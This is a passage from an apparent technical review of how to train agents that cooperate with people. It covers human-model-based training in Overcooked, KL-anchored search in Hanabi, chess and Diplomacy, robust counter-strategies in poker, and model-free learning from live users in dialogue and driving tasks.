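In this repeat, the agents used a different learning algorithm, had memory, and saw the kitchen from their own position. The clones used larger networks and didn't need the random-move rule, although they again did worst in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. The advantage over self-play therefore doesn't seem to depend on one set of recordings or one way of training.

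Strouse and colleagues did not find the clone-trained agent's earlier advantage over a population. They trained 32 agents with one another, and these agents delivered about as much soup with people as the clone-trained agent did. They suspect that the three agents in the earlier study were too few to stay different from each other. Participants still preferred the clone-trained agent to the population's agents (p = .003), so it may have been a more agreeable partner in ways that deliveries didn't measure. Both did worse than an agent trained with a deliberately varied set of artificial partners.

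### Failures that average scores hide

An agent can score well on average and still fail badly in uncommon situations. Carroll and colleagues put their agents online for anyone to play with. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reports that even in Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen, these agents stopped making progress when a person left plates on several counters. Agents trained with a human model also failed this way. Some agents stood in a corner, and others repeatedly put down an onion and picked it up.

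Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, looked for such failures systematically. They wrote tests that put an agent in situations where the right response is obvious. For instance, if the partner stops moving, the agent should take over the partner's tasks. No agent trained by reinforcement learning passed more than 65% of the tests. The tests were not unreasonably hard, since a hand-designed planning agent passed 86% of those about unusual states, 95% of those about unusual partners and 75% of those meant to require memory.

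Knott and colleagues first tried to measure robustness by having people play with the agents, but people varied so much that the researchers could learn little without a huge sample. Trials with 60 or 114 participants can detect a difference in average score, but they are unlikely to reveal how often an agent fails in a rare situation.

### Did the clone help only by being erratic?

The clone's actions were partly random, so an agent training with it encountered many situations that never arise in self-play. The agent may have learned to cope with unfamiliar situations in general, in which case any sufficiently erratic partner would have worked as well as a model of people. Carroll and colleagues raised this possibility and gave two reasons to doubt it. Population-based training, which is supposed to produce robust agents, had the same trouble as self-play. The joint planner also did badly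 with the proxy, even though a planner can work out what to do from any state.

The reply about populations now looks weak, because the population of 32 did much better than the population of three. The planning result is stronger evidence. Unfamiliar states can't explain the joint planner's failure, so a wrong assumption about the partner must be enough to cause harm. But only the exact model clearly helped a planner, so the result provides little evidence about whether a model as rough as the clone helps because it resembles people.

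Gessler and colleagues directly tested how much varied states matter, using pairs of AI agents. They trained ten agents separately by self-play. For a second group of ten, they repeatedly paired the agents, saved every tenth state from those games, and used the saved states as starting points for further self-play. No agent in either group trained with another. The scores below are averages per game.

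| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: own copy | Ordinary self-play: other agents | Varied starts: own copy | Varied starts: other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Training from varied starting states, without any model of a partner, greatly improved play with unfamiliar agents in the last three kitchens. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most failures between separately trained agents in this game happen because the agents trained on too narrow a range of states, not because their conventions clash.

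That conclusion may not hold for people. In Cramped Room, ordinary self-play agents already did almost as well with one another as with their own copies, so varied starts had little room to help. Yet in this kitchen, among others, Carroll and colleagues found that the clone-trained agent did better with people. The two studies trained their agents differently, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people cause difficulties that other self-play agents don't.

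Knott and colleagues found that varying the starting states of training games by drawing them from human play made agents more robust on the team's tests but lowered their average reward in validation.

Strouse and colleagues found that their clone-trained agent did poorly with partners whose networks had random, untrained weights, so training with a clone had not made it robust to partners in general. They also noticed that people spend little time moving. Self-play agents never meet such slow partners in training, but clone-trained agents do, as do agents trained with a mixture of skilled and unskilled artificial partners, like the agent that did best in their trial. Part of the clone's value may therefore have come from the fact that it often stands still, as people do, and a designer could build that into a partner without fitting a model to recordings.

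Agents trained with imperfect artificial partners work well with people. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested several methods with 80 participants in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The agent that scored highest was trained by self-play with random actions mixed into its partner's behaviour. The randomness may not fully explain its score, because this agent also learned to predict its partner's actions. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also reports good results with 40 people after training with a range of deliberately suboptimal partners.

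Carroll and colleagues proposed training a single self-play agent in many different kitchens. They thought this might work better because the agent would have to find more general ways of cooperating. Jha and colleagues also ran a similar experiment, training agents by self-play on huge numbers of computer-generated kitchens that didn't include the two used in the trial. With people, these agents outscored ordinary self-play agents that had trained in the test kitchens. They didn't match the score of the agent trained with a randomised partner, but participants rated them as better at adapting and less frustrating.

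These results show that variety can recover much of what self-play loses, as Carroll and colleagues had thought possible. They don't show whether a clone adds anything beyond variety, because the trial by Jha and colleagues included no clone-trained agent. Two other recent trials also lacked one. Zhang and colleagues compared six methods that use no human data, and used clones only for testing. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), a study with 119 participants, includes a "BR" baseline, but this is a best response to a population of artificial agents rather than to a clone.

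A direct test would train an agent with a control partner that waits as often as the clone and is as unpredictable, but whose choices are otherwise unrelated to human play. If that agent did as well with people as one trained with the clone, the clone's finer resemblance to people would not have mattered. Carroll and colleagues may have tried something similar. One of their reviewers mentions an added comparison with a "noisy optimality condition", presumably a skilled partner that makes random mistakes, but doesn't give the result.

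## How can scarce data be used without trusting the model too far?

Every model of human behaviour needs a default for situations with few or no recorded examples. Plain behaviour cloning leaves this default to the network's random starting weights, but a designer can choose a better one. One option is to assume that people play skilfully until the data show otherwise. Another is to let the agent depart from recorded human behaviour only when the expected gain is large enough. Poker researchers assume that the other player is trying to hurt the agent wherever observations are few, which works well in poker but mostly fails in cooperative games.

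### Starting from a skilled player

Yang and colleagues' method, the *optimal behaviour prior*, assumes that people, despite their mistakes, act more like an optimal player than a random one.

The designer first trains an agent by self-play in a large family of kitchens. Yang and colleagues used about 10¹³ layouts, and the agent practised in around 1.5 million of them. The human model has the same network architecture, so the designer copies the agent's weights into it. The designer then trains the human model on human games with cross-entropy loss, stopping when the loss on held-out games starts to rise. Finally, a new agent learns a best response to this model across the whole family of kitchens.

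Yang and colleagues interpret the starting weights as a Bayesian prior, meaning a belief held before seeing the data. This is easiest to see with a single probability. Suppose the prior says that a partner picks up an abandoned dish with probability 0.9, and this belief counts for as much as s = 10 observations. If partners actually took the dish on a fraction f of n recorded occasions, the estimate becomes

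(s · 0.9 + n · f)/(s + n)

The estimate is 0.73 after two pickups in five occasions and 0.45 after 40 in 100. A network has no single number s, and fitting it in one state also changes its predictions in others, but the effect is similar. The model moves further from the skilled agent's behaviour towards people's where there are more examples.

In a variant, Yang and colleagues froze every layer of the network except the last, so the human games could change only how the network turned its existing description of the kitchen into actions. This raised the clone's score in the harder kitchens and slightly lowered its loss on held-out data.

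When paired with the artificial stand-in for a person, the agents trained against these clones scored highest in almost all of the five unseen kitchens, though sometimes by slim margins. They tended to keep out of the stand-in's way, whereas self-play agents often forced it to change course. In most kitchens, they also did at least as well as agents trained in that same kitchen against a clone fitted to games played there.

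The agent trained against a plain clone started from the self-play agent's weights but ended up worse than that agent at working with the stand-in. This is consistent with the better results that Carroll and colleagues got with plain clones, because they fitted one clone per kitchen and gave it a hand-picked summary of the state. Yang and colleagues gave their clone the full state and used it in kitchens that weren't in its training data. They conclude that, in this game, assuming an optimal partner works well unless the designer can get a sufficiently good human model.

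All the test partners were simulated, and the main one suited the method unusually well because it behaved almost exactly like a skilled cook slowed down. It chose the easiest next task and planned an efficient way to do it, and its only flaw was that it did nothing on half of its steps. Yang and colleagues also built two partners that made mistakes in their movements and choice of task, and report that preliminary experiments with them gave similar results. Unlike people, none of the simulated partners learned during a game.

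The method is likely to fail where people are competent in a different way from the self-play agent. In Hanabi, for example, a human model that started from a self-play agent would predict that people use that agent's arbitrary hint meanings wherever there was too little recorded play to correct them. Assuming a skilled partner by default also tends to make plans that depend on the partner look better than they are, such as leaving a dish on the counter when people would take it only half the time.

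### Staying close to what people do

A designer can also restrain the agent itself. Let τ(a) be the probability that the clone takes action a in the current state, and Q(a) the estimated return from taking a and then playing on. An unrestrained agent picks the action with the highest Q. An anchored agent chooses its probabilities π(a) to maximise

Σₐ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σₐ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a))

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from τ. It is zero when the agent copies the clone exactly, and it grows as the agent favours actions to which the clone assigns low probability. λ is the penalty, in units of return, for each unit of divergence.

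The probabilities have to add up to 1, so the derivation needs a Lagrange multiplier μ for that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero gives

Q(a) − λ log(π(a)/τ(a)) − λ − μ = 0

The last two terms are the same for every action. So log(π(a)/τ(a)) equals Q(a)/λ plus a constant, and therefore

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

For example, suppose the clone gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and their estimated returns are 1 and 2. With λ = 1, the weights are 0.7e ≈ 1.90 and 0.3e² ≈ 2.22. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.46 and 0.54. With λ = 10, the probabilities stay near the clone's, at about 0.68 and 0.32. With λ = 0.1, the policy takes the second action more than 99.9% of the time.

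An action b becomes more likely than an action a only if

Q(b) − Q(a) > λ log(τ(a)/τ(b))

In the example with λ = 1, the second action needs an advantage above 0.85, and its advantage is 1. The less often people take an action, the larger its estimated advantage must be. This weakens the optimiser's curse, because training no longer rewards small estimated gains from actions that people rarely take.

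#### Better human models in chess and Go

The same formula can improve the human model. Clones of strong players are often weaker than the players they copy, probably because strong players plan ahead and the clone doesn't. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, added planning to existing clones but anchored it to the clone's own predictions. (In chess and Go, they used a standard tree search that implicitly penalises a slightly different divergence.)

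In chess, a clone of players rated 1900 to 1999 correctly predicted 53.2% of their moves. Adding a search of 50 simulated lines of play per move, anchored to the clone, raised this to 54.3%. In Go, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. These gains are small, but the anchored versions also won more than 85% of their games against the plain clones. When the anchor was too weak, they predicted moves less accurately than the plain clones in both games.

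#### Hanabi with people

Hu and colleagues used anchoring at three stages to build a Hanabi agent. They began with a clone fitted to about 235,000 two-player games from the website BoardGameArena. The clone averaged 19.7 points out of 25 when it played with a copy of itself.

Hu and colleagues first improved this clone. For each move, a search estimated Q by playing out thousands of possible continuations, and the formula combined these estimates with the clone's probabilities. Varying λ produced players of different strengths. They generated 250,000 games this way, which took 42 hours on 500 graphics processors, and fitted a new human model to them. Playing with copies of itself, the new model averaged between 21.8 and 22.7 points, depending on λ.

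They then trained an agent as a best response to the new model and anchored its choices to the original clone, with λ set to 0.1. If the clone gives an ordinary hint a probability of 0.7 and an odd one a probability of 0.001, the agent prefers the odd hint only if its expected score is at least 0.66 points higher. The agent therefore no longer chooses an odd hint just because it happens to make the human model play very slightly better.

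During play, the finished agent also searched before each move, this time anchored to its own trained policy. The trained network could choose arbitrarily bad moves if a real partner did something that never came up in training, but a few steps of simulated play can often show that a move would be disastrous.

For comparison, Hu and colleagues trained an ordinary best response, with no anchor, to the original clone. It averaged 23.2 points with the clone. In the first human trial, 56 people of varying skill each played one game with each agent and one with an expert human player, without knowing which partner was which.

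| Partner | All 56 people | 17 beginners | 23 intermediate players | 14 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 14.5 | 9.1 | 14.6 | 23.1 |
| Ordinary best response | 16.7 | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 |
| Anchored agent | 17.2 | 14.5 | 18.5 | 19.3 |

The ordinary best-response agent scored more than six points lower with people than with the clone, partly because many of the people were weaker players than the clone. The anchored agent led the ordinary agent by half a point overall, which is well within the margin of error, and scored slightly lower than the ordinary agent with beginners and intermediate players.

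Hu and colleagues thought anchoring would help most with experts, so they ran a second trial in which experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. The anchored agent averaged 22.2 points over 113 games, 32% of them perfect, and the ordinary agent averaged 21.2 over 111 games, 23% of them perfect. Hu and colleagues report p-values of 0.097 for the score and 0.058 for perfect games, but their standard errors imply that these tests are one-sided. Two-sided tests would give about 0.19 and 0.11. Repeated games by the same expert are also not fully independent. The evidence that the anchored agent is better with people is therefore suggestive at most.

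The trials also can't show which stage helped, because Hu and colleagues could not afford to test the stages separately.

#### Diplomacy with people

The board game Diplomacy is a second test. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and write their orders at the same time. They need one another's support to advance, although only one can win. In the version without messages, they can signal intentions only through their moves. A player's score is the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of the squares for all players, so equally good players average 1/7, or 14.3%.

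Jacob and colleagues found that a search with λ = 0.1 predicted human moves about as well as the clone did, but scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of the clone. With λ = 0.001, the search both scored higher and predicted human moves better than a search with no anchor.

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) kept their agent, Diplodocus, anchored to a human clone throughout self-play training. Diplodocus models the other players as a mixture of types, some close to the clone (high λ) and others freer to seek reward (low λ), and plays with a low λ itself. A rival agent that started from a human clone but had no lasting anchor drifted away from human play, so starting from a clone isn't enough to keep an agent's behaviour human-like during long training.

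In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, each game had one agent and six humans. The last column below comes from separate games among AI agents, including clones of people and agents that plan by search.

| Agent | Average score with people | Average score among AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, stronger anchor | 27% ± 4% | 28% ± 1% |
| Diplodocus, weaker anchor | 26% ± 4% | 29% ± 1% |
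| Best response to the clone | 23% ± 4% | 18% ± 1% |
| Self-play without human data | 13% ± 3% | 13% ± 1% |

The two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among players with more than two games. Their lead over the best response to the clone is clear in games among AI agents but not in games with people, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge. In the games with people, all three agents that used a clone did much better than the agent trained by self-play without human data.

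#### When the anchor itself is wrong

An anchored agent inherits the clone's mistakes. Suppose the right response to a hint is to play a card that the hint didn't touch, but the clone was trained on too few examples of this and gives the play a probability of 0.01. The formula then penalises the agent for playing as a good human would. Fukushima and Puphal's clone, fitted to 1,700 games, was missing this kind of convention.

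In an unfamiliar state, the anchor may have no effect. If the clone gives every action the same probability, log τ(a) is the same for all of them, so only Q distinguishes them. Anchoring therefore gives most of its protection earlier, by discouraging the unusual moves that lead to unfamiliar states. It can't help much if the agent reaches one anyway, for instance because a partner did something unexpected.

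Anchoring also needs a reasonably good clone. Hu and colleagues say the method's main limitation is the large amount of data needed to train theirs, and no experiment here tested anchoring with a few dozen games.

### Trust in proportion to the evidence

Poker players face a similar problem with an opponent instead of a partner. They want to exploit the opponent's habits, but a response based on a wrong model can lose heavily. In two-player limit Texas hold'em, each player has two hidden cards, five shared cards appear in stages, and the players bet in four rounds. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss.

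A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies (the usual word for policies in this field) in which each is a best response to the other. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a fixed average result, called the value of the game, against any opponent. The *exploitability* of a strategy is how far its average result falls below this value when the opponent plays a best response to it.

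Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, proposed a compromise called the *restricted Nash response*. It assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays to hurt the agent as much as possible. The agent therefore maximises

p · J(π, Ĥ) + (1 − p) · min J(π, H′)

where the minimum is over every possible opponent H′. With p = 1 this is the ordinary best response to the model, and with p = 0 it is an equilibrium strategy.

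Rock-paper-scissors shows the trade-off between exploiting a model and limiting the loss if it is wrong. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the model predicts that the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. Always playing paper earns 1/4 on average if the model is right, but loses 1 every time to an opponent who switches to scissors. Playing rock a third of the time and paper two thirds earns 1/6 if the model is right and loses at most 1/3 on average, which is two thirds of the gain for a third of the maximum loss. A restricted response assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays to beat the agent. It is the equilibrium (each move a third of the time) for p below 2/3, the mixture of rock and paper for p between 2/3 and 8/9, and always paper above that.

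The agent's chosen strategy earns at least as much against the model as any strategy that is equally or less exploitable. If one of those strategies earned more, it would score higher on the first term and at least as high on the second, so the agent would have chosen it.

Johanson and colleagues compared the two kinds of response against eight poker programs. Each response used a model of one program, usually based on millions of observed hands. The researchers chose p so that the restricted responses had an exploitability of about 100 thousandths of a bet per hand. The results below use the same unit. For comparison, a player who always folds loses 750.

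| Program modelled | Best response: against that program | Best response: average over all eight | Restricted response: against that program | Restricted response: average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | +2,170 | −142 | +582 | +78 |
| A80 | +1,048 | −148 | +293 | +46 |
| PsOpti4 | +137 | −129 | +85 | +43 |
| S1399 | +118 | −11 | +112 | +58 |

The best response to A60 beat A60 by a huge margin but lost to every other program. The restricted responses gave up much of the largest gains but had positive averages. An approximate equilibrium strategy, which used no opponent model, averaged +56, slightly more than three of the seven restricted responses in the full experiment. Restricted responses are therefore worth using only if the opponent is likely to resemble the model.

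#### When the observations run out

A single p treats the whole model as equally reliable, although some situations come up in thousands of hands and others never do. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) tested how much this matters against an overly aggressive program that could lose at most 28 thousandths of a bet per game to a perfect response. Where they had no observations, the model assumed that the opponent would always call (match the current bet).

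The restricted response overfitted to the model even with a million observed games. As p rose, it earned more against the model but, past some point, less against the real program. This is the same kind of model exploitation as in the kitchen. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising p could make the response do worse against that program than an equilibrium strategy would, while also making it more exploitable.

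The source of the games mattered too. The million games had paired the program with a simple player that never folds, which forced the program into a wide range of situations. When Johanson and Bowling instead used a million games that the program had played against itself, the restricted response was useless. Those games presumably showed accurately how the program played in the situations it usually reached, but they contained nothing about many situations that a different opponent would cause. Recordings of people playing with each other have the same shortcoming.

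Their remedy, the *data biased response*, sets the probability separately at each decision point. If the recordings contain n observations of the opponent at that point, one version uses

p = p_max · n/(s + n)

where p_max is the designer's upper limit and s sets how much evidence the designer requires. With no observations, p is zero and the agent prepares for the worst. With s = 1 and p_max = 1, five observations raise it to 5/6. Another version raises p steadily until there are ten observations and then keeps it at p_max.

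Both versions avoided the overfitting, even with p_max = 1. The version that rises until ten observations still worked when the number of observed games fell from a million to 100. With only 100 or 1,000 games, it gained very little over the equilibrium strategy, but it became only slightly more exploitable as long as p_max was below 1. It could also use games the program had played against itself, although it did better with the more varied games.

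Removing the always-call assumption was not enough. A version that relied fully on the model after a single observation still overfitted, so having few observations was a problem, as well as having none.

The weight n/(s + n) is the same one that the observed frequency received in the kitchen example with a skilled prior. Johanson and Bowling prove that their formula gives the best worst-case result over a set of priors, each counting for at most s observations. The optimal behaviour prior is a single guess about what people do where data are missing, whereas the data biased response is designed for the most damaging guess.

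#### Larger games and guaranteed limits

Johanson and Bowling could see both players' cards in every observed game, which real players can't do. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) points out that a player normally can't count the opponent's choices at each decision point, because hidden cards leave it unclear which point the opponent was at. It also argues that existing methods fail to model even an unchanging opponent accurately in small games.

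Many games are also too large to solve in advance, so a program has to search a few moves ahead during play. Earlier methods of this kind used the opponent model for those few moves and then assumed perfect play. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) extends the restricted Nash response to mistakes the opponent makes after those moves. When the search reaches its limit, each player picks from a short list of complete strategies for the rest of the game. In the branch where the opponent follows the model, the model's strategy replaces the opponent's list.

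A game of Battleships on a 2 × 2 board illustrates this. Each player hides a one-square ship, and the opponent always shoots at the top left corner last. An earlier method that looked one or two opponent moves ahead gained nothing from this habit, while the newer method put its ship in that corner and won every time. In a small poker game called Leduc hold'em, the newer method earned 2.3 against one opponent that made mistakes late in the game, compared with 1 for the earlier method. The difference was much smaller against 1,000 randomly generated opponents, where the newer method earned 2.54 and the earlier one 2.48.

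Milec and colleagues assume the designer already has the opponent model, so they don't address how to fit one from scarce data. The full guarantee also requires the list to include every strategy worth considering, and a medium-sized game of Battleships has about 10²⁵ of them. With only two strategies on the list in Leduc hold'em, the method could not produce an unexploitable strategy even when the designer wanted one.

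The program in Li and Huang's *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) treats a habit as real only when a confidence interval for its frequency lies clearly away from equilibrium play. It then computes a restricted response and, before using it, calculates exactly how much a worst-case opponent could win against it. If that amount exceeds a limit set by the designer, the program discards the response. A wrong model can therefore reduce the program's winnings but can't push its expected loss past the limit.

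In Leduc hold'em, the limit was 0.15 chips per hand. The program played 800 hands against each of 24 opponents, and by the end its average gain over equilibrium play had reached 0.21 chips per hand. An equal mix of an ordinary best response and equilibrium play gained 0.23, but a worst-case opponent could have won 2.04 chips per hand from it.

This caution requires a lot of data. If an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10%, confirming the difference takes around 1,000 observations, and 800 hands supply only a few dozen for each type of situation. Against 12 opponents with many small deviations from equilibrium, the program acted on the habits of one after 800 hands and of seven after 5,000. In a larger version of the game, three opponents made a blunder worth at least 1.3 chips per hand to a player who knew about it. The program gained nothing from it because the situation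 in which it occurred was too rare for the program to confirm the blunder.

### Why cooperative games have no equally safe default

Preparing for the worst works in poker because an equilibrium strategy guarantees the value of the game against any opponent. It can fail in cooperative games. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) argues this about adversarial training, in which one agent learns to minimise another's reward. In a zero-sum game, this exposes weaknesses that the other agent can fix, but in a cooperative game the adversary can ruin the result for both players, whatever the other does.

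In Forced Coordination, the kitchen where neither cook can serve a dish alone, a partner who stands still keeps the score at zero against every possible agent. The second term of the restricted Nash response is then zero for every policy, and the agent maximises

p · J(π, Ĥ) + (1 − p) · 0

For any p above zero, this gives the ordinary best response to the clone, so the safeguard has no effect in the kitchen where the agent depends most on its partner.

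Caution can still be useful when the agent has something worthwhile to do alone. In the dish example, carrying the dish earns 6, and leaving it earns 10 if the partner takes it. With five observations, s = 2 and p_max = 1, the agent gives the observed frequency a weight of 5/7 and otherwise assumes that the partner ignores the dish. It then leaves the dish only if the partner took it all five times. If partners really take it half the time, the chance of wrongly leaving the dish drops from 18.8% to 3.1%. If they take it nine times in ten, leaving it is the right choice, and the chance of missing this rises from 8% to 41%. Reducing errors from trusting people too much therefore adds errors from trusting them too little, and in a cooperative game much of the return may come from trusting them.

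A designer might replace the saboteur with a sensible partner who plays an equilibrium strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, it doesn't matter which equilibrium the partner plays. Johanson and colleagues note that a player from one equilibrium pair and an opponent from another also form an equilibrium, with the same result. Cooperative games lack this property. In the ring-shaped kitchen, a clockwise cook from one successful pair will collide with an anticlockwise cook from another.

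The game with ten levers is an extreme case, because any lever gives an equilibrium if both players choose it. An agent that prepares for the worst partner picks one of the ten at random with nearly equal probability, which guarantees an average reward of only about 0.1.

Bakhtin and colleagues describe a related result in Diplomacy, where their earlier self-play agent, trained without human data, reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of the game. An equilibrium strategy is safe against anyone in that version. In the seven-player game, the same method averaged a score of 13% with people, slightly less than an equal share. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that unlimited computing power would not fix this, because self-play can settle on any of a huge number of conventions and people use only a few of them.

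Counting observations can still show where a clone of a partner has too little data. The designer must then choose what kind of partner the agent trains with in those situations. A skilled cook, a cautious human-like player and a varied group of artificial partners are all reasonable choices, but none guarantees a minimum score with a real person who behaves differently.

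## Can an agent learn from people without modelling them?

An agent can improve its policy from real interactions without predicting what a person will do. In *model-free learning*, it tracks how much reward followed its actions and repeats the ones that led to high reward. There is no human model Ĥ, so the agent can't learn to exploit errors in one. However, this takes a very large number of new interactions with people, unless the designer can use existing recordings.

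### Learning from real responses

In the dish example, carrying the dish earns 6, while leaving it earns 10 or nothing, depending on whether the partner takes it. Let Q be the agent's estimate of what leaving the dish is worth. Each time the agent leaves one, it receives a reward r and applies the update

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

This is the Q-learning rule from the flight-booking study, simplified for a decision with no later steps. The learning rate α sets how far one result moves the estimate Q. With α = 0.1 and Q = 5, a partner who takes the dish raises the estimate to 5.5. If the next partner walks past, it falls to 4.95. The agent never estimates the probability that a partner takes the dish.

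In a case this simple, the agent gains nothing by skipping the model. If it averaged its rewards over n attempts, it would get 10p̂, the same value a designer gets by estimating the probability first. After five attempts, it would have the same 18.8% risk of wrongly preferring to leave the dish.

Practising with people helps an agent when a model would predict their responses wrongly. The agent's rewards come from people's real responses to its current policy, so it samples J(π, H) directly. If it tries a strange hint in Hanabi and the hint confuses people, its score drops.

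With α = 0.1, if the agent keeps leaving the dish and partners take it half the time, Q goes on fluctuating around 5 with a standard deviation of about 1.15, and is above 6 roughly a fifth of the time. Lowering α to 0.01 cuts the standard deviation to 0.35, but the agent then adapts more slowly when people change. The weight of an old estimate falls to a tenth after 22 attempts with α = 0.1, and only after about 230 with α = 0.01.

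Poor exploration can do more lasting damage. Suppose partners take the dish nine times in ten, so leaving it is worth 9 on average. If an agent tries each option once and then keeps to the better one, there is a 10% chance that its partner ignores the dish the one time the agent leaves it. The agent will then carry every dish itself and never collect the experience that would correct its mistake.

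### What the practice would cost

Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues report in *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction* that conventional reinforcement learning typically needs around 100,000 conversations to train a telephone dialogue system that allows for speech recognition errors. If each call lasts two minutes, that is about 3,300 hours of talking. The researchers paid people to call their own system and collected 2,960 conversations in 24 days. At that rate, collecting 100,000 would take more than two years.

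Games require even more human time. Zhang and colleagues trained each kitchen agent for 3 billion steps, which would take a person playing five steps a second about 167,000 hours, or 19 years without a break.

### A telephone service that learned from its callers

Gašić and colleagues reduced the number of calls by using each one to update the estimates for similar situations. They modelled Q as a *Gaussian process*, which gives every combination of situation and action an estimated value and an uncertainty, and assumes that similar situations have similar values.

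A one-turn call shows the effect, using settings from the group's later experiment. Every estimate starts at 0 with a standard deviation of 4, and the noise in a reward has a standard deviation of 5. A successful call earns 20 points minus 1 per turn, here 19. The estimate for that situation and action rises to

19 × 16/(16 + 25) ≈ 7.4

and its standard deviation falls from 4 to 3.1. The estimate for the same action in a nearby situation also rises, to about 6.2 if the two situations are 3 units apart on the system's scale.

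The system also uses its uncertainty to explore. For each possible action, it draws a random value from that action's distribution, then takes the action with the highest value. It therefore tries actions that might turn out well and mostly avoids those with strong evidence against them. In simulation, this gave steadier results during training than a rule that also used the uncertainty but explored at random intervals.

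In the first live trial, in 2011, a system gave callers information about restaurants and pubs in Cambridge. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk received a task, such as finding a pub that allowed children and had a television, and pressed 1 or 0 at the end of the call to report success or failure. The system began by acting at random, and in one early call it asked somebody looking for such a pub to confirm that they wanted a French restaurant. After 680 calls, its success rate was statistically indistinguishable from that of a policy trained with a user simulator.

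The trial continued to 2,960 calls from 252 people, and success rates began to rise and fall in long cycles, partly because the rewards were unreliable. When the system had failed to provide everything the task required, callers still reported success 26% of the time with a random policy, 57% during live learning and 68% with the simulator-trained policy. People find a system's failures harder to notice once it behaves sensibly. Model-free learning treats the reported reward as correct, so it can learn to satisfy a caller who has misjudged the result.

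In *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction* (2013), Gašić, Breslin and colleagues tried again with a richer system that described each situation with 129 features. They used a call for training only if the caller's verdict agreed with an automatic check against the assigned task, which left 1,081 of 1,274 calls. They then compared a policy trained on 1,000 live calls with two policies trained with a simulator.

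| Training | Test calls with people | Success | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 calls with people | 410 | 96.8% ± 0.9 | 13.4 ± 0.3 |
| 10,000 simulated calls | 400 | 93.5% ± 1.2 | 12.5 ± 0.3 |
| 100,000 simulated calls | 397 | 91.2% ± 1.4 | 11.6 ± 0.4 |

The policy trained with people did better than both of the others, with at most a tenth as much training. Longer training with the simulator may have made the policy worse, as model exploitation would, but the drop from 93.5% to 91.2% could be chance. The simulator followed an agenda to reach a goal, so the result doesn't show how a clone fitted to a few recordings would have compared.

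Two features of the trial made learning easier than it would be in an ordinary service. The researchers knew what each caller was supposed to want, which let them discard unreliable verdicts. The system also chose among only 16 broad actions and left the details to hand-written rules.

### Three ways to learn to merge

In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) compared model-free learning with two kinds of human model in a driving task. A program rather than a person drove the "human" car in every experiment, so the researchers knew exactly how it made decisions.

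The robot car starts in the middle of three lanes, with trucks ahead in the middle and right lanes. The human-driven car is behind it, in the middle or left lane. The robot does best by merging left in front of the human, who will slow down to make room. If the robot waits for the human to pass, it loses time.

The *goal-based* model assumes that the driver has several aims, such as making progress, staying in lane and avoiding other cars, and learns only how much weight the driver gives each one. Swamy and colleagues call this a theory of mind. The *black-box* model is a neural network that predicts the driver's movements without that assumption. The robot uses either model's predictions to plan its route. The model-free agent learns by trial and error with proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm Carroll and colleagues used in the kitchen.

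The goal-based model did best when its assumptions were correct. It assumed that drivers avoid collisions, so even when the model had learned only from the human car driving alone, the robot could work out that the driver might give way.

More data did not help the black-box model unless the data included strong reactions to the robot. One version learned from recordings in which the robot drove past at a constant speed. These showed only mild reactions, and the network did not extrapolate to the strong reaction that a merge would cause. Another version alternated between driving with its current model and learning from the results, and it failed too. The model predicted no useful reaction, so the robot waited, and the new data therefore contained no strong reaction that could correct the model.

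Swamy and colleagues got around this circularity by adding data from the best possible policy, computed from the simulated driver's true rules. The black-box model then matched the goal-based one, using about ten times as much data. A real designer could not generate this data without already knowing the driver's rules, but recordings of people merging in front of each other might serve instead.

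The model-free agent needed several orders of magnitude more data than either model-based method and never performed as well. The other methods also received the cars' equations of motion and could plan with them, so the lack of a driver model may not explain the whole gap. In an earlier version of the study, Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues first let the model-free agent practise alone on the road, which requires no human data, but it did no better when the other car appeared.

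#### When the assumptions about the driver are wrong

Both versions of the study also changed the simulated driver so that the goal-based model was wrong. Some drivers had blind spots, some planned only one step ahead, and some stopped in panic when a car came close behind. The two versions reached different conclusions.

In the earlier version, from January 2019, the robot started behind the human car and did best by edging it out of the way. The goal-based model settled after about 250 samples. A black-box model that learned from its own interactions overtook the goal-based model after 500 samples with the short-sighted driver and after 900 with a driver with different preferences about distance. With the panicking driver, the black-box model was far better.

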